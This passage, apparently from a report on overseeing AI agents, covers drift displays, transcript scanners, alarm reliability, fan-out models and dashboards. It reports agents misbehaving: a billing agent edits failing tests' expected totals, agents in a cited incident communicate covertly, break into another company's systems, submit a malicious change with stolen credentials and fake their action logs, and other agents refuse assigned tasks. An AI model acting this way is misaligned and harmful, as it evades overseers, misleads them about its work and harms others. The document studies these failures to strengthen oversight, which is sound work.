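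The agent could also state its current goal in its own words. When Arike and colleagues asked for this at the end of each run, the answers largely agreed with the drift scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never stated a wrong goal, while GPT-4o mini did so in a large majority of runs. The newer models' answers were less revealing, because several models identified the right goal but failed to pursue it. A wrong answer is a clear warning to the overseer, but the display shouldn't mark a correct one green, because it is only weak evidence that the agent is pursuing that goal.

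None of the experiments above tested a drift display on people overseeing agents. The experiments on gradual change and trends used photographs, patient monitors, a simulated plant and a radar screen, while the agent studies measured agents or detection software. Zhao and colleagues' AgentGUI checks for drift automatically, but their score for that check counted missing files. A direct test would give overseers long runs, some with planted drift, and record how soon they noticed the drift and how often they objected to runs that were on course. It should include a condition in which overseers have other work to do, given what happened with the change log.

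Until someone runs that test, the main reason to restate the goal is that it's easy to do. In hour four of the billing run, the panel would need only two lines: the engineer's sentence, "Invoices must come out exactly as before," and the agent's latest change, "Expected totals in two invoice tests altered by one cent."

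## How automated scans choose what a person reads

A display can help an overseer judge a run they have already opened, but a team whose agents finish a thousand runs a week must also decide which ones to open. Many teams use a scanner to make that choice. A scanner is a program that reads transcripts and flags passages for a person to read. Some scanners match words or patterns, while others send the transcript to a language model with a question about it.

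*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, by Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), METR and several other organisations, is the fullest guide to building an automated scan. Its examples use Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that AISI built with the company Meridian Labs.

### From a vague worry to a scanner

In the guide's running example, agents scored unexpectedly badly on a set of cybersecurity puzzles, and the researchers wanted to know whether to trust the scores. They first gathered the transcripts into one fixed collection, leaving out empty and incomplete runs. That makes sense when measuring ability, but an overseer should keep incomplete runs because an agent may have done damage before it crashed.

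Then they read some transcripts themselves. In several low-scoring runs, the agent had called a key step "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading runs of different lengths, runs that nearly reached a limit, and successes that took unusually few steps, since the agent may have found a shortcut.

A scanner that searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few refusals but missed those worded differently. The researchers therefore narrowed their question to whether the agent had refused the task. They had a language model sort each transcript into one of four categories: an earnest attempt, a partial refusal that still made progress, an indirect refusal, or a persistent refusal. They gave it whole transcripts because an agent might refuse at first and comply later.

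The scan was tried on ten transcripts, then twenty. Sometimes the scanning model carried on with the puzzle instead of grading the transcript, so the guide recommends stating plainly what the scanner's job is and where the transcript begins and ends. It also recommends asking the scanner to explain its grade before giving it and to cite the relevant lines, because scanners sometimes report things that aren't in the text.

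The guide suggests splitting long transcripts into pieces, since models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long input. This works for sudden faults but can miss drift, because hour five of the billing run contains nothing obviously wrong when read alone. A scanner looking for drift needs the original instruction with every piece. A useful question for that run would be, "Did the agent change the expected result of a test that had just failed? Cite the failure and the edit."

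### Checking the scanner against people

The next step is to have people label a sample of transcripts and compare their labels with the scanner's. Two common measures are recall (another name for the hit rate) and precision (the share of flags that are correct). F1 combines them into one score that is high only when both are high.

On 400 labelled transcripts, the refusal scanner had an F1 of 0.998 and chose the correct category out of the four 99% of the time. However, refusals are fairly easy to recognise, and a single researcher supplied the labels. Dubois and colleagues recommend using several labellers for anything more subjective, which would usually include drift.

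The comparison also showed that the definition of indirect refusal left out cases where agents abandoned a puzzle by declaring it unsolvable. The researchers added these cases to the definition and compared the scanner with the labelled set again. Anyone who revises a scanner this way should then test it on new transcripts, because it will tend to look more accurate on the examples used to revise it.

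In Inspect Scout, a reviewer opens a result, reads the model's explanation and clicks through to the messages it cites. Meridian Labs' *Workflow* suggests labelling transcripts from the same screen. This is convenient, but a reviewer who has just read the scanner's verdict may be inclined to agree with it, so these labels are better for finding mistakes than for measuring accuracy. Dubois and colleagues advise hiding the scanner's output from labellers where possible.

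Scanners can run while agents work or afterwards. UK AISI's *Scanners* notes that they often return a result only when they detect something. A run without a flag may be fine, or the scanner may have missed a problem. Runs may also have no flag because the scan failed, so a dashboard should mark those runs "not scanned" instead of grouping them with scanned runs that had no flag.

### Refusals in 6,390 transcripts

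An earlier case study shows how much people can learn before they use a language model. In 2025, UK AISI analysed 6,390 transcripts from nine models that had each attempted 71 cybersecurity tasks ten times. Many transcripts were longer than 10,000 words.

AISI staff first read some of the failed attempts at ten tasks. They saw that one model, labelled B4, often refused to take part, and that others gave up after a while and began writing summaries or asking for help. Staff then counted messages and tool calls. About 30% of B4's transcripts were around 800 messages long, and 95% of its messages in those were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 was typing its refusals into the tool for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. AISI concluded that it couldn't say whether B4 could solve tasks it had never tried.

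While reading, staff had noticed refusals by B4 and a second model, B5, and keyword searches confirmed them. A language model then labelled individual messages from a subset of the tasks. Three other models said that the task was impossible, asked for more information or told the user what to do in 20% to 60% of their messages in unsolved tasks.

AISI accepted the scanner's labels without checking them against human ones, which it lists as a limitation of the study. The scanner was also given only one message at a time and no tool calls, so it could detect an agent that said it was giving up but not one whose work had drifted off task. The message counts were solid evidence and took almost no effort to produce. However, B4 repeated one sentence hundreds of times, which made its problem unusually easy to count.

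### Grouping runs to find what nobody looked for

Grouping similar runs can reveal problems that nobody thought to scan for. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, built Docent, a tool for this kind of analysis. Users originally described a behaviour, had a model search for it and then clustered the results. Transluce's *Search and clustering* no longer recommends this as the main workflow.

In the newer method, described in Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, a model answers a question about each transcript separately, such as whether and why the agent tried to open files that don't exist. Another step sorts those answers by cause. Transluce's *Docent Agent* then splits each group into smaller ones until they are specific enough for a developer to act on. For example, it might split "missing files" into "the agent guessed a folder name" and "an earlier step deleted the file".

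Its example targets failures that are both common and specific. That suits a developer who wants to fix the most frequent fault, but an overseer may care more about a group of only two runs. If groups are listed by size, two runs in which the agent edited failing tests could appear below 200 runs with a harmless formatting error.

Software can also map actions or whole runs. It turns the text of each one into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It can then draw each one as a dot, with similar items close together, and a person can inspect small groups that lie apart from the rest. Anthropic's Clio, a 2024 tool that clusters summaries of chatbot conversations, revealed a network of accounts that was mass-producing text to manipulate search engines. The network was detectable because its accounts used similar prompts, although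 no single conversation had broken the rules.

Like a tree of event sequences, such a map shows what is unusual, not necessarily what is wrong. If a thousand agents all skipped the full test suite, they would form the largest and most normal-looking group. The map also depends on what text the designer puts into it. "Edit a test file" looks the same whether the agent is adding a test or weakening one, unless the text includes the change itself.

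### How well models locate errors

A scanner has to find where a run went wrong before it can send a reviewer to the right passage. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on this task, using 148 agent transcripts in which people had marked 841 errors. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged about 11% accuracy when it had to give both the location and the type of an error, with 18% on web research transcripts and 5% on longer software repair transcripts. Some transcripts were too long for three of the models to read.

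Scores fell as transcripts got longer, and they varied by type of error. Gemini 2.5 Pro did fairly well at recognising that an agent had deviated from its goal, with an F1 of 0.70, but almost every model scored zero on cases where the agent had lost track of earlier context or instructions. Many of the marked errors were minor, and 42% were formatting mistakes or ignored instructions. A low score on TRAIL therefore doesn't mean a model would miss the same share of serious problems.

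In *CodeTracer* (2026), models located faulty steps substantially better in logs that software had organised into a clearer structure than in raw logs. Three models, including GPT-5, reached F1 scores of 46% to 48%.

The most detailed test is Traverse, a benchmark of 1,423 runs in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Six models had to find the first mistake in each faulty run. The best found the exact step in 27% of software-engineering runs and 32% of runs in a computer terminal. The models were often close, though. GPT-5.5 found the exact step in 22% of the software runs but came within three steps in 49%. When a person opens a flag, the dashboard should therefore show several steps on either side of the flagged one.

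The models also had to classify each run as containing a mistake or not. Their F1 scores are less impressive when compared with that of a scanner that flags every run. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Runs | Scanner | Faulty runs flagged | Sound runs flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | GPT-5.5 | 82% | 55% | 70% |
| Software | Claude Opus 4.6 | 32% | 17% | 43% |
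| Software | Flag every run | 100% | 100% | 68% |
| Terminal | GPT-5.5 | 98% | 80% | 87% |
| Terminal | Claude Opus 4.6 | 92% | 51% | 88% |
| Terminal | Flag every run | 100% | 100% | 86% |

On the software runs, five of the six models had a lower F1 than flagging every run would have produced. Three quarters of the terminal runs contained a mistake, so a model could score well there by flagging nearly all of them. F1 does not count sound runs that a model correctly leaves unflagged, and most of an overseer's runs will be sound.

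Labs have released stronger models since, and scanners can do much better on narrower questions, as FaithDetector did when it checked agents' claims against their transcripts. Its test used different models and tasks from Traverse, so it's unclear how much the narrower question helped. Training also helps. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model on labelled runs, and it located first mistakes better than the much larger ones. (They named it Scout, but it has nothing to do with Inspect Scout.)

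Pattern-matching scans did badly on the most serious cases. In a separate audit of their runs, Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions, such as deleting data when the task didn't require it, and a scan missed 77% of them. Reading only the end of a run would also have worked poorly, because the last step looked correct in 84% of the failed software and terminal runs.

Traverse is less informative about drift. In about 43% of the failed runs the researchers studied, the failure built up gradually, with no single decisive mistake. The test of finding the first mistake doesn't cover those runs, even though they are the most similar to the billing run.

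### A thousand runs, ten of them bad

When problems are rare, even a good scanner raises mostly false alarms, as a human overseer does. Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs are bad, and a scanner flags 90% of the bad runs and 5% of the others. It flags about 59 runs, of which 9 are bad. If a reviewer reads all 59 and recognises 60% of the bad ones, they catch about 5 of the original 10.

The table shows what would change that result. The last row uses GPT-5.5's rates on the software runs in Traverse.

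| Case | Runs to read | Bad runs among them | Bad runs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 59 | 9 | 5.4 |
| Scanner flags every bad run | 60 | 10 | 6.0 |
| Scanner raises half as many false alarms | 34 | 9 | 5.4 |
| Reviewer recognises 80% of bad runs | 59 | 9 | 7.2 |
| No scanner, 59 runs chosen at random | 59 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.5's rates | 551 | 8 | 4.9 |

The scanner is worth having because it helps the reviewer catch about fifteen times as many bad runs as reading at random would. Once it finds 90% of bad runs, most of the remaining misses happen when the reviewer reads a flagged bad run and accepts it. At that point, a team would gain more from a display that shows the evidence clearly than from a perfect scanner.

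Common accuracy scores can hide the number of false alarms. Inspect Scout's summary reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad runs flagged and the share of good runs left alone. The scanner in this example scores 92.5%. If half the runs in a validation set were bad, 95% of its flags would be correct, but only 15% of its flags are correct in the thousand real runs. Before relying on a scanner, a team should recalculate its precision using a realistic estimate of how common problems are.

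### Flags as alarms

People respond differently to alarms when most of them are false, and psychologists were studying this long before AI agents existed. Joachim Meyer distinguished two kinds of trust in an alarm: compliance, which means acting when it sounds, and reliance, which means assuming that all is well when it doesn't. One would expect false alarms to reduce compliance and misses to reduce reliance.

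In 2007, Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley compared the effects of misses and false alarms on 32 students, who did a tracking task while an automated aid helped them monitor a system for faults. An aid prone to misses appeared to affect only reliance, the students' trust that no alarm meant no fault. An aid prone to false alarms also weakened compliance, their readiness to act on an alarm, and did more harm to overall performance. A reviewer who has opened a dozen pointless flags might likewise stop trusting the scanner altogether.

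People may also ignore alarms in proportion to how often they are false. In 1995, James Bliss and colleagues found that the share of alarms most people responded to roughly matched the share that were genuine. A reviewer who did this with the 59 flags would open about nine at random and catch roughly one bad run instead of five. The participants in these experiments had other work to do, as most overseers will, but nobody has measured the effect on people reviewing agents' transcripts.

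Wickens and Dixon also combined the results of 20 studies to ask how reliable an aid has to be. When reliability was below about 70%, people did worse with the aid than without it. That figure is hard to apply to a scanner, because problems were much more common in the experiments than in the runs it scans. The scanner in the example is correct on 95% of all runs but on only 15% of those it flags, so it is above 70% by the first measure and below it by the second.

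Grading alarms by how likely a problem is can reduce the damage from false alarms. Robert Sorkin and colleagues proposed such alarms, and concluded in 1988 that they could help people divide their attention between tasks. Suppose a stricter setting of the scanner flags 6 of the bad runs and 5 of the good ones. The dashboard could list those 11 as urgent and the other 48 as possible. More than half of the urgent flags would be correct, which gives the reviewer a reason to take them seriously. However, 3 bad runs would be in the longer list, which the reviewer may never get to.

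Control rooms also limit how many alarms an operator receives. A widely used guideline from EEMUA, an association of companies that run industrial plants, recommends an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes in normal operation, and no more than ten in the first ten minutes after something goes wrong. Transcripts need a lower limit because each flag takes longer to resolve. The annotators for TRAIL spent 30 to 40 minutes on each transcript, so 59 flagged transcripts would take about 34 hours. A team with ten hours a week can read about 17. It should either set the scanner to flag about that many or have reviewers start with the cited passages and read further only when something looks wrong.

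### Reading runs that nobody flagged

If people read only the transcripts that the scanner flags, they will never see the bad runs it misses. Every bad run in their records will be one the scanner flagged, so it will appear to catch them all. Dubois and colleagues therefore recommend also reviewing a sample of transcripts in which the scanner found nothing.

The sample should be at least partly random. Reviewers tend to choose runs that are long, failed or strange. Those runs are useful for finding problems, but reviewers can't use them to estimate how many problems remain in runs that look ordinary. Reading a random sample can also reveal a kind of problem that no scanner covers. AISI's staff discovered B4's refusals by reading, and only then knew what to search for.

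A reviewer learns little from a small sample when problems are rare. In the example, if a reviewer reads 60 of the 941 unflagged runs at random and finds nothing wrong, up to about 45 of the rest could still be bad, at the 95% confidence level. Reading 300 and finding nothing wrong would lower that limit to about 8 if the reviewer recognises every bad run, or about 14 if the reviewer recognises only 60% of them.

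Small samples can still be useful. Thirty runs a week add up to more than 1,500 in a year, which is enough to notice if the scanner is missing far more than expected, provided that the agents, tasks and scanner stay roughly the same. If a team changes any of them, it should keep the samples from before and after the change separate. It can also read a larger share of the runs where a miss would do more harm, such as those with access to customer data, as long as it records how it chose them and adjusts the estimate to account for the uneven sampling.

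### Reviewing 1,200 agents in six days

The largest published review of this kind followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test communicated on an unsanctioned message board and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three researchers spent six days at OpenAI examining the records of about 1,200 agents. The records included about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

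How OpenAI selected the transcripts affected what the researchers could learn. On their first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. The researchers could use these to study how the attack happened, but not to determine how many agents stayed out of it. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts that mentioned the message board, regardless of what the agent had done there.

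To check whether this collection was complete, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the board's activity, but parts of transcripts were missing, so they could see only a little over 90% of it. A sample of 100 is large enough here because the researchers were checking where most messages came from, rather than looking for rare ones. If 5% of the messages had come from agents outside the set, the chance of tracing all 100 would be below 1%.

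The researchers couldn't read the transcripts themselves, so they gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, many of which managed sub-agents of their own. These agents looked for patterns and picked out a small number of passages for people to inspect. METR estimates that the analysis used about $400,000 in computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, too much to check thoroughly.

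The researchers caught some serious mistakes. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change with an innocent-looking description, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked a second agent to review the episode, it suggested that the first analysis had been too harsh. A second opinion from another copy of the same model is a weak check because both copies may share the same bias.

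Some of the counts depended heavily on how the question was worded. A scan for agents interested in tampering with their own transcripts found at least 20% under a narrow definition and about 50% under looser ones that included some other kinds of tampering. Another scan found 96 transcripts in which an agent had faked the record of a tool call, but it missed at least one case the researchers already knew about, so they treated 96 as a minimum. Testing a scanner on known cases takes little effort, and any team can do it.

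Those faked records also weaken the action log, which overseers normally rely on because the harness writes it. Some of these agents had broken into the system that ran their commands, so the log showed one command while the agent ran another. The examples METR found were small, obvious tests, but the researchers say they can't rule out more careful tampering, which would have been harder to detect.

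METR also couldn't rule out deception by the agents doing the analysis. About 5% of the agents in the incident had run on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that was now reading the evidence. METR noticed no lies but wasn't confident it would have noticed any. With more time, reviewers could give the same passages to another developer's model and read a random sample of transcripts themselves before seeing any model's account of them.

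## How one person watches several agents

METR's researchers could examine about 1,200 agents in any order because the agents had stopped. An engineer with five agents running has to choose which one to look at while the other four keep working. Many heavy users of agents already run several at once. Research on how people divide their attention among several running systems began with instrument panels and later moved on to robots and drones.

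### How often to look at each agent

In the 1960s, the human-factors researcher John Senders used signal processing to work out how often someone has to look at a dial to keep track of it. If the fastest fluctuation in a signal repeats W times an hour, the signal's bandwidth is W, and an observer needs at least 2W readings an hour to reconstruct it. An observer with several dials should look at each one with a frequency proportional to its signal's bandwidth.

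Suppose the share of an agent's work that falls outside its task takes at least 40 minutes to rise and fall. W is then 1.5 cycles an hour, so the overseer needs to look three times an hour, or once every 20 minutes. If each look takes one minute, watching five such agents takes a quarter of the overseer's time.

In Senders's original experiments, people monitoring several dials looked more often at the ones that moved faster. *Visual sampling processes revisited* replicated this work with 86 people, who watched videos of six dials and pressed a key when any pointer crossed a limit. The results closely resembled the original ones. Participants looked at irregular intervals, and their chance of looking at a dial depended on its pointer's position and speed. Senders had also modelled this pattern, according to *On Senders's models of visual sampling behavior*.

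A dashboard could help the overseer decide when to check each agent by estimating when it will reach a limit. An agent that has $5 of its budget left and spends $6 an hour will run out in 50 minutes, so the overseer doesn't need to check its budget for a while. Such estimates work for gradual changes, including some drift, but not for sudden faults, because an agent can delete a database between any two checks. Sudden faults need an automatic alert or a permission request, however often the overseer checks.

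Senders's basic rule also leaves out how much each dial matters. The psychologist Christopher Wickens and colleagues later proposed a broader model called SEEV, for salience, effort, expectancy and value. People look more at things that catch the eye, that they expect to change or that matter to their task, and less at things that take effort to reach. Only expectancy and value are good reasons to look. Suppose one agent changes a prototype 20 times an hour and another changes customers' bills twice an hour, but a mistake in the bills would do 30 times as much harm. Multiplying frequency by harm gives 20 for the prototype and 60 for the bills, so the billing agent deserves more attention, though it may get less if its panel is in another browser tab.

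The designer can change how much each display stands out and how much effort it takes to check. In the replication, people's glances followed Senders's rule more closely when the fastest-changing dials were in the middle of the panel rather than at the edges. On an agent dashboard, the middle should probably hold the agents whose problems would do the most harm if missed, even if those agents seldom change.

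### How many agents one person can handle

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, called the number of robots that one person can operate effectively the fan-out. It depends on two times. Neglect time is how long a person can leave a robot alone before its performance becomes unacceptable, and interaction time is how long they need to put it right:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

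With 20 minutes of neglect time and 5 minutes of interaction time, the fan-out is 20/5 + 1 = 5. The engineer spends five minutes on one agent, then five on each of the other four, and returns to the first just as it needs attention again. The formula assumes that agents are alike and independent, that none of them waits, and that the engineer has nothing else to do.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time to the formula:

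fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each agent waits five minutes for attention, the fan-out drops to 20/10 + 1 = 3. An agent may wait because the overseer is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell also cite studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Even if no agent had to wait, that limit would allow the overseer 17.5 minutes of work in each 25-minute cycle, enough for three agents.

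In one study, 12 people each supervised four simulated drones on bombing missions. Problems the operator had not noticed caused an estimated 63% of the drones' waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Including all waiting time lowered the predicted fan-out, the number of drones one person can supervise, by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. The drop was 36% with the most automated version, which armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Operators struggled with a version that predicted busy periods and recommended schedule changes, because they became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and stopped noticing the drones.

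Only three people used each version, and everyone had four drones, so the experiment couldn't show how many drones a person could manage. The formula also treats waiting as if it used up the operator's time, although the researchers counted a problem as unnoticed only when the operator was idle. That makes reducing unnoticed waiting a good goal for a display. In the example, an alert that cut the waiting from five minutes to one would raise the fan-out from 3 to 4.3 without the engineer working any faster.

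Olsen and Wood came closer to a direct test in *Fan-out*. They gave students 18 simulated robots to search a maze and measured the average number moving at once. The students raced each other for prizes, because earlier participants had made little effort.

| Type of robot | Few obstacles | Many obstacles | Many obstacles, smaller screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at an obstacle | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
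| Bounces off and continues | 3.4 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| Plans a way round | 9.1 | 5.1 | 4.0 |

The robot's ability and the difficulty of the task both made a large difference. Students also kept about a fifth fewer of the best robots moving when they had to scroll around the maze on a smaller screen. The formula described most of the results but worked poorly when people could barely keep one robot busy.

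Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by leaving a robot alone until it got stuck. This made their fan-out predictions too high, because people stepped in earlier when they saw a dead end ahead or didn't trust the robot. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) also found that the two most common models overestimate fan-out. Their model separates how long a robot can work alone from how long the person thinks it can. The larger the gap between the two, the further actual fan-out falls below what the robot's capabilities would allow.

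An overseer can also overestimate neglect time, especially when an agent drifts. The billing agent worked for six hours without asking for help, but it changed the expected invoice totals at 3:47. An engineer who took six hours as its neglect time would have returned more than two hours late.

### Coming back after an interruption

Overseers spend part of their interaction time finding out what has changed. St. John and Smallman (2006), in *Getting Back Up to Speed*, divide recovery from an interruption into four stages: preparing beforehand, remembering what one was doing, finding what has changed, and working out what it means. They focus on the third because displays seldom help with it. In one of their experiments, people who saw only a current map of aircraft missed up to 48% of the significant changes that occurred during interruptions of two minutes or less.

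Smallman and St. John's *Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool* describes two experiments with a table called CHEX, short for "change history explicit". Students watched a simulated airspace for threatening changes, such as an aircraft changing course or speed, and an arithmetic task interrupted them. CHEX listed each change with its time, type and aircraft. Selecting a row highlighted the aircraft on the map, and users could sort the rows.

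In the first experiment, students with only the map correctly identified 34% of critical changes, and their confidence in their ability fell by 26% after they tried the task. A plain list of changes improved performance, but drawing a red circle around every changed aircraft did not improve it further. In the crowded airspace, students identified changes 40% faster with CHEX than with the circles.

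The second experiment included instant replay, which showed the missed period at 20 times normal speed. Students reported 60% of significant changes with replay, the same as with the map alone. They reported almost 80% when the replay marked each change, and 100% with CHEX. Smallman and St. John think replay appeals to people because it is familiar and realistic. But viewers still have to spot the changes themselves, and they lose more time while they watch. At the same speed, a replay of the six-hour billing run would last 18 minutes.

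The 100% score depended on software whose rules already defined which changes mattered. An overseer's change table would miss anything its rules didn't cover, such as a looser reading of "exactly". The result also seems to conflict with the radar experiment by Vallières and colleagues, in which a change log didn't help people who had other work. But CHEX users could sort the table and jump from a row to the map. Someone returning from an interruption can also give the table their full attention, so it may be more useful then than during live monitoring.

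Replay may be more useful when people can choose what to see. In *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Scott, Mercier and colleagues had nine students supervise four simulated drones and gave some of them a timeline with a bookmark for each event. Selecting a bookmark showed the map as it was at that moment, and one version could also replay a chosen period at about ten times normal speed. Students with either version noticed 90% of events, while those without a timeline noticed 75%, but the groups were very small and the timeline didn't make recovery from interruptions significantly faster. Several found the timeline cluttered. They relied mainly on bookmarks for targets and threats, so Scott and colleagues recommend showing only events relevant to the operator's goals.

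### Following an agent from another task

An overseer who is working on something else can also keep a small status display in view. *Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested one with 30 people who did arithmetic while an AI agent copied students' scores into a spreadsheet. The researchers had the agent put two random errors into each column. A correct entry earned 3 points and a wrong one lost 12, so ignoring the agent carried a large penalty.

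Sidekick shows a small window with a one-sentence summary, a screenshot and a colour. After each action, a model compares the screen before and after to judge whether the action worked. The window turns yellow after more than three failures in a row, orange after more than six and red after more than eight. At red, Sidekick also pauses the agent. When the user returns to the agent, Sidekick plays a narrated summary with pictures of what the agent did. The study compared Sidekick with an ordinary chat window, and with a chat window plus a small text display that never changed colour.

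| Display | Spreadsheet errors | Spreadsheet score | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 2.5 | 79 | 148 |
| Chat and small text display | 2.3 | 69 | 139 |
| Sidekick | 1.3 | 98 | 163 |

Sidekick roughly halved the errors without lowering arithmetic scores, and with no detectable increase in how often or how long people checked on the agent. Its advantage over plain chat in total score could be due to chance (p = 0.079). The text display did not improve on chat. One participant said its unchanging colour "made it seem everything was fine", which is a good reason not to use a permanently green background.

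The experiment can't show which part of Sidekick helped. Many participants praised the colours, but two isolated wrong scores wouldn't make four failures in a row, so people may have found those errors through the summary or the live view of the agent's actions. The colours would be even less useful for drift. Sidekick counts an action as successful if its result matches either the user's request or the agent's current subgoal. Each edit to the payments service matched the billing agent's subgoal of consistency, so the window could have stayed green throughout hour five.

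### Preventing problems and correcting them

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares whole ways of working with an agent rather than single features. It classifies oversight strategies by how the person and the agent divide the work and how closely the person stays involved. In the study, 48 people used agents on live websites under four of these strategies.

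The choice of strategy had a more reliable effect on how often people faced problematic actions than on whether they corrected the ones they could see. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but people's success in stopping the rest didn't improve as much. No strategy was rated best on every measure, and contexts differed most clearly in how much people trusted the agent.

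Preventing problems is worthwhile even if people get no better at correcting them. Suppose agents take 40 problematic actions under one strategy and 20 under another, and people correct 30% in both cases. That leaves 28 uncorrected under the first strategy and 14 under the second. A manager who counted only interventions would see 12 and 6, and might conclude that overseers were less careful under the second strategy.

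The correction rates may not be fully comparable, because each strategy left people with different problems to correct. If planning removed the obvious problems, the rest would have been harder to recognise. Interviews and comments suggested that whether people stepped in depended partly on whether they could tell, while the agent was working, that a risky moment called for their judgement. Chen and colleagues conclude that more human involvement isn't enough to make oversight effective.

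For an overseer of five agents, this is a reason to spend time on the plans before the agents start. The overseer still needs to check on the agents later, because they often drop planned steps, and the billing agent's worst changes came from problems it met while working.

### When an agent should interrupt

An agent that asks about every step takes up all of the overseer's time, but if it asks only at the end, it may have to redo hours of work. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a scheduling problem, where the aim is to finish the task as quickly as possible.

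A simplified calculation shows how the trade-off works. Suppose each step takes *s* minutes and goes wrong with a small probability *p*, a check takes *c* minutes, and the agent must redo everything after an error. Checking every *k* steps costs about c/k + p × s × k/2 minutes per step, which is lowest when

k = √(2c / (p × s))

If a check takes two minutes, a step takes one minute and each step has a 1% chance of error, the best interval between checks is 20 steps. Checks and repeated work then add about 12 seconds per step, compared with two minutes if the overseer checks every step. This assumes that a check always finds the error and that redoing the work repairs the damage. If an action can't be undone, the agent should ask before taking it, whatever the interval.

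*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends a similar division. Written limits define what an agent may do without approval, consequential actions need explicit verification, and software checks whatever doesn't require judgement. For the rest, the agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents all the changes together. This is a position paper, so these are proposals based on earlier research, not experimental results.

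Reviewing work in batches should help with drift, because related changes appear side by side. In the billing run, one batch could contain the failed invoice tests, the new rounding rule and the edited totals. But reviewers comment less on each file as a change grows, so a batch can become too large to read carefully. The agent also shouldn't decide alone where a batch ends, because it could put a failed test in one batch and the edit to that test in the next. The software could keep a failed test and all later edits to it in the same batch.

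An agent should interrupt the overseer when it is about to take an irreversible action or cross a written limit, or when it can't continue without an answer. Everything else can wait for the next batch. If two equally urgent questions arrive together, the overseer should answer the shorter one first. If one takes a minute to answer and the other takes five, this order means an agent waits one minute instead of five.

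Mitchell and colleagues also recommend breaks, task rotation and shifts for long runs, arguing that overseeing agents wears down the attention and skills it requires. Someone starting a shift did not see the earlier hours of the run, so they need at least as much help catching up as someone returning from a meeting.

### The first screen for five agents

Suppose the engineer last looked at 3:30 and returns at 5:00, measured from the start of the billing run. The other four agents below are also invented.

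| Agent and instruction | State | New since 3:30 | Since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Billing:** "Invoices must come out exactly as before. Change only what the move requires." | Running, outside its limits | 2 expected totals edited after tests failed; 9 payments files changed | 15 files changed outside billing |
| **Accounts:** "Remove duplicate customer accounts." | Stopped for 12 minutes | Asks to delete 212 accounts | None deleted |
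| **Charts:** "Update the charting library." | No data for 40 minutes | Unknown after 4:20 | 8 files changed by 4:20 |
| **User guide:** "Replace outdated screenshots." | Batch ready for review | 14 pages changed | 14 of 60 pages changed |
| **Search:** "Halve the response time." | Running, within its limits | No breaches | $12 of $40 spent |

The billing agent comes first because it may do more damage every minute, whereas the accounts agent is only losing time. A pause button beside the billing agent would let the engineer stop it before reading further. Selecting "2 expected totals edited" should open the whole episode. Replays should not start automatically, though the engineer could play back one episode on request.

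The last column keeps the original baseline visible. Without it, an engineer who returned every half hour might accept two or three more files each time and never notice that the total had reached 15.

| Element | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Table of changes, linked to where each one happened | Tested with students watching simulated aircraft |
| Only events that bear on the goal | Suggested by the habits and comments of a few students supervising simulated drones |
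| State shown by colour, with a short summary | Tested with one AI agent, as part of Sidekick but not separately |
| Finished work grouped into batches | Proposed by Mitchell and colleagues, not tested |
| Original instruction, totals since the start, "no data" label and order by urgency | Inferred from other findings, not tested on overseers of agents |

The software also has to record when the engineer last looked. Opening the page for two seconds shouldn't clear the list, so the engineer should mark each agent as reviewed. The software should keep a separate record for each person. Otherwise, a colleague who takes over at 5:00 could find an empty "new" column beside a billing agent they have never checked.

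## How existing trace viewers compare

Parts of a screen for overseeing agents already exist in software people use every day, though most of that software serves another purpose. Researchers who test models use trace viewers to find out why an agent passed or failed. Developers use logging products to find slow, expensive or broken steps. Coding agents come with session screens that mainly show users which agent is waiting for an answer. Some research prototypes are closer to what an overseer needs.

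### Viewers for evaluation researchers

Inspect View, the viewer in UK AISI's open-source testing software Inspect, lists the tasks in an evaluation with a score for each attempt. Selecting an attempt opens its messages and tool calls. Many of the examples in the viewer's guide, *Log Viewer*, concern grading mistakes, such as code that treats "1,242" and "1242.00" as different answers. Users can group all the attempts at one task to see why an agent succeeded once and failed the next time. The guide refers users to a programming interface for comparing separate evaluations.

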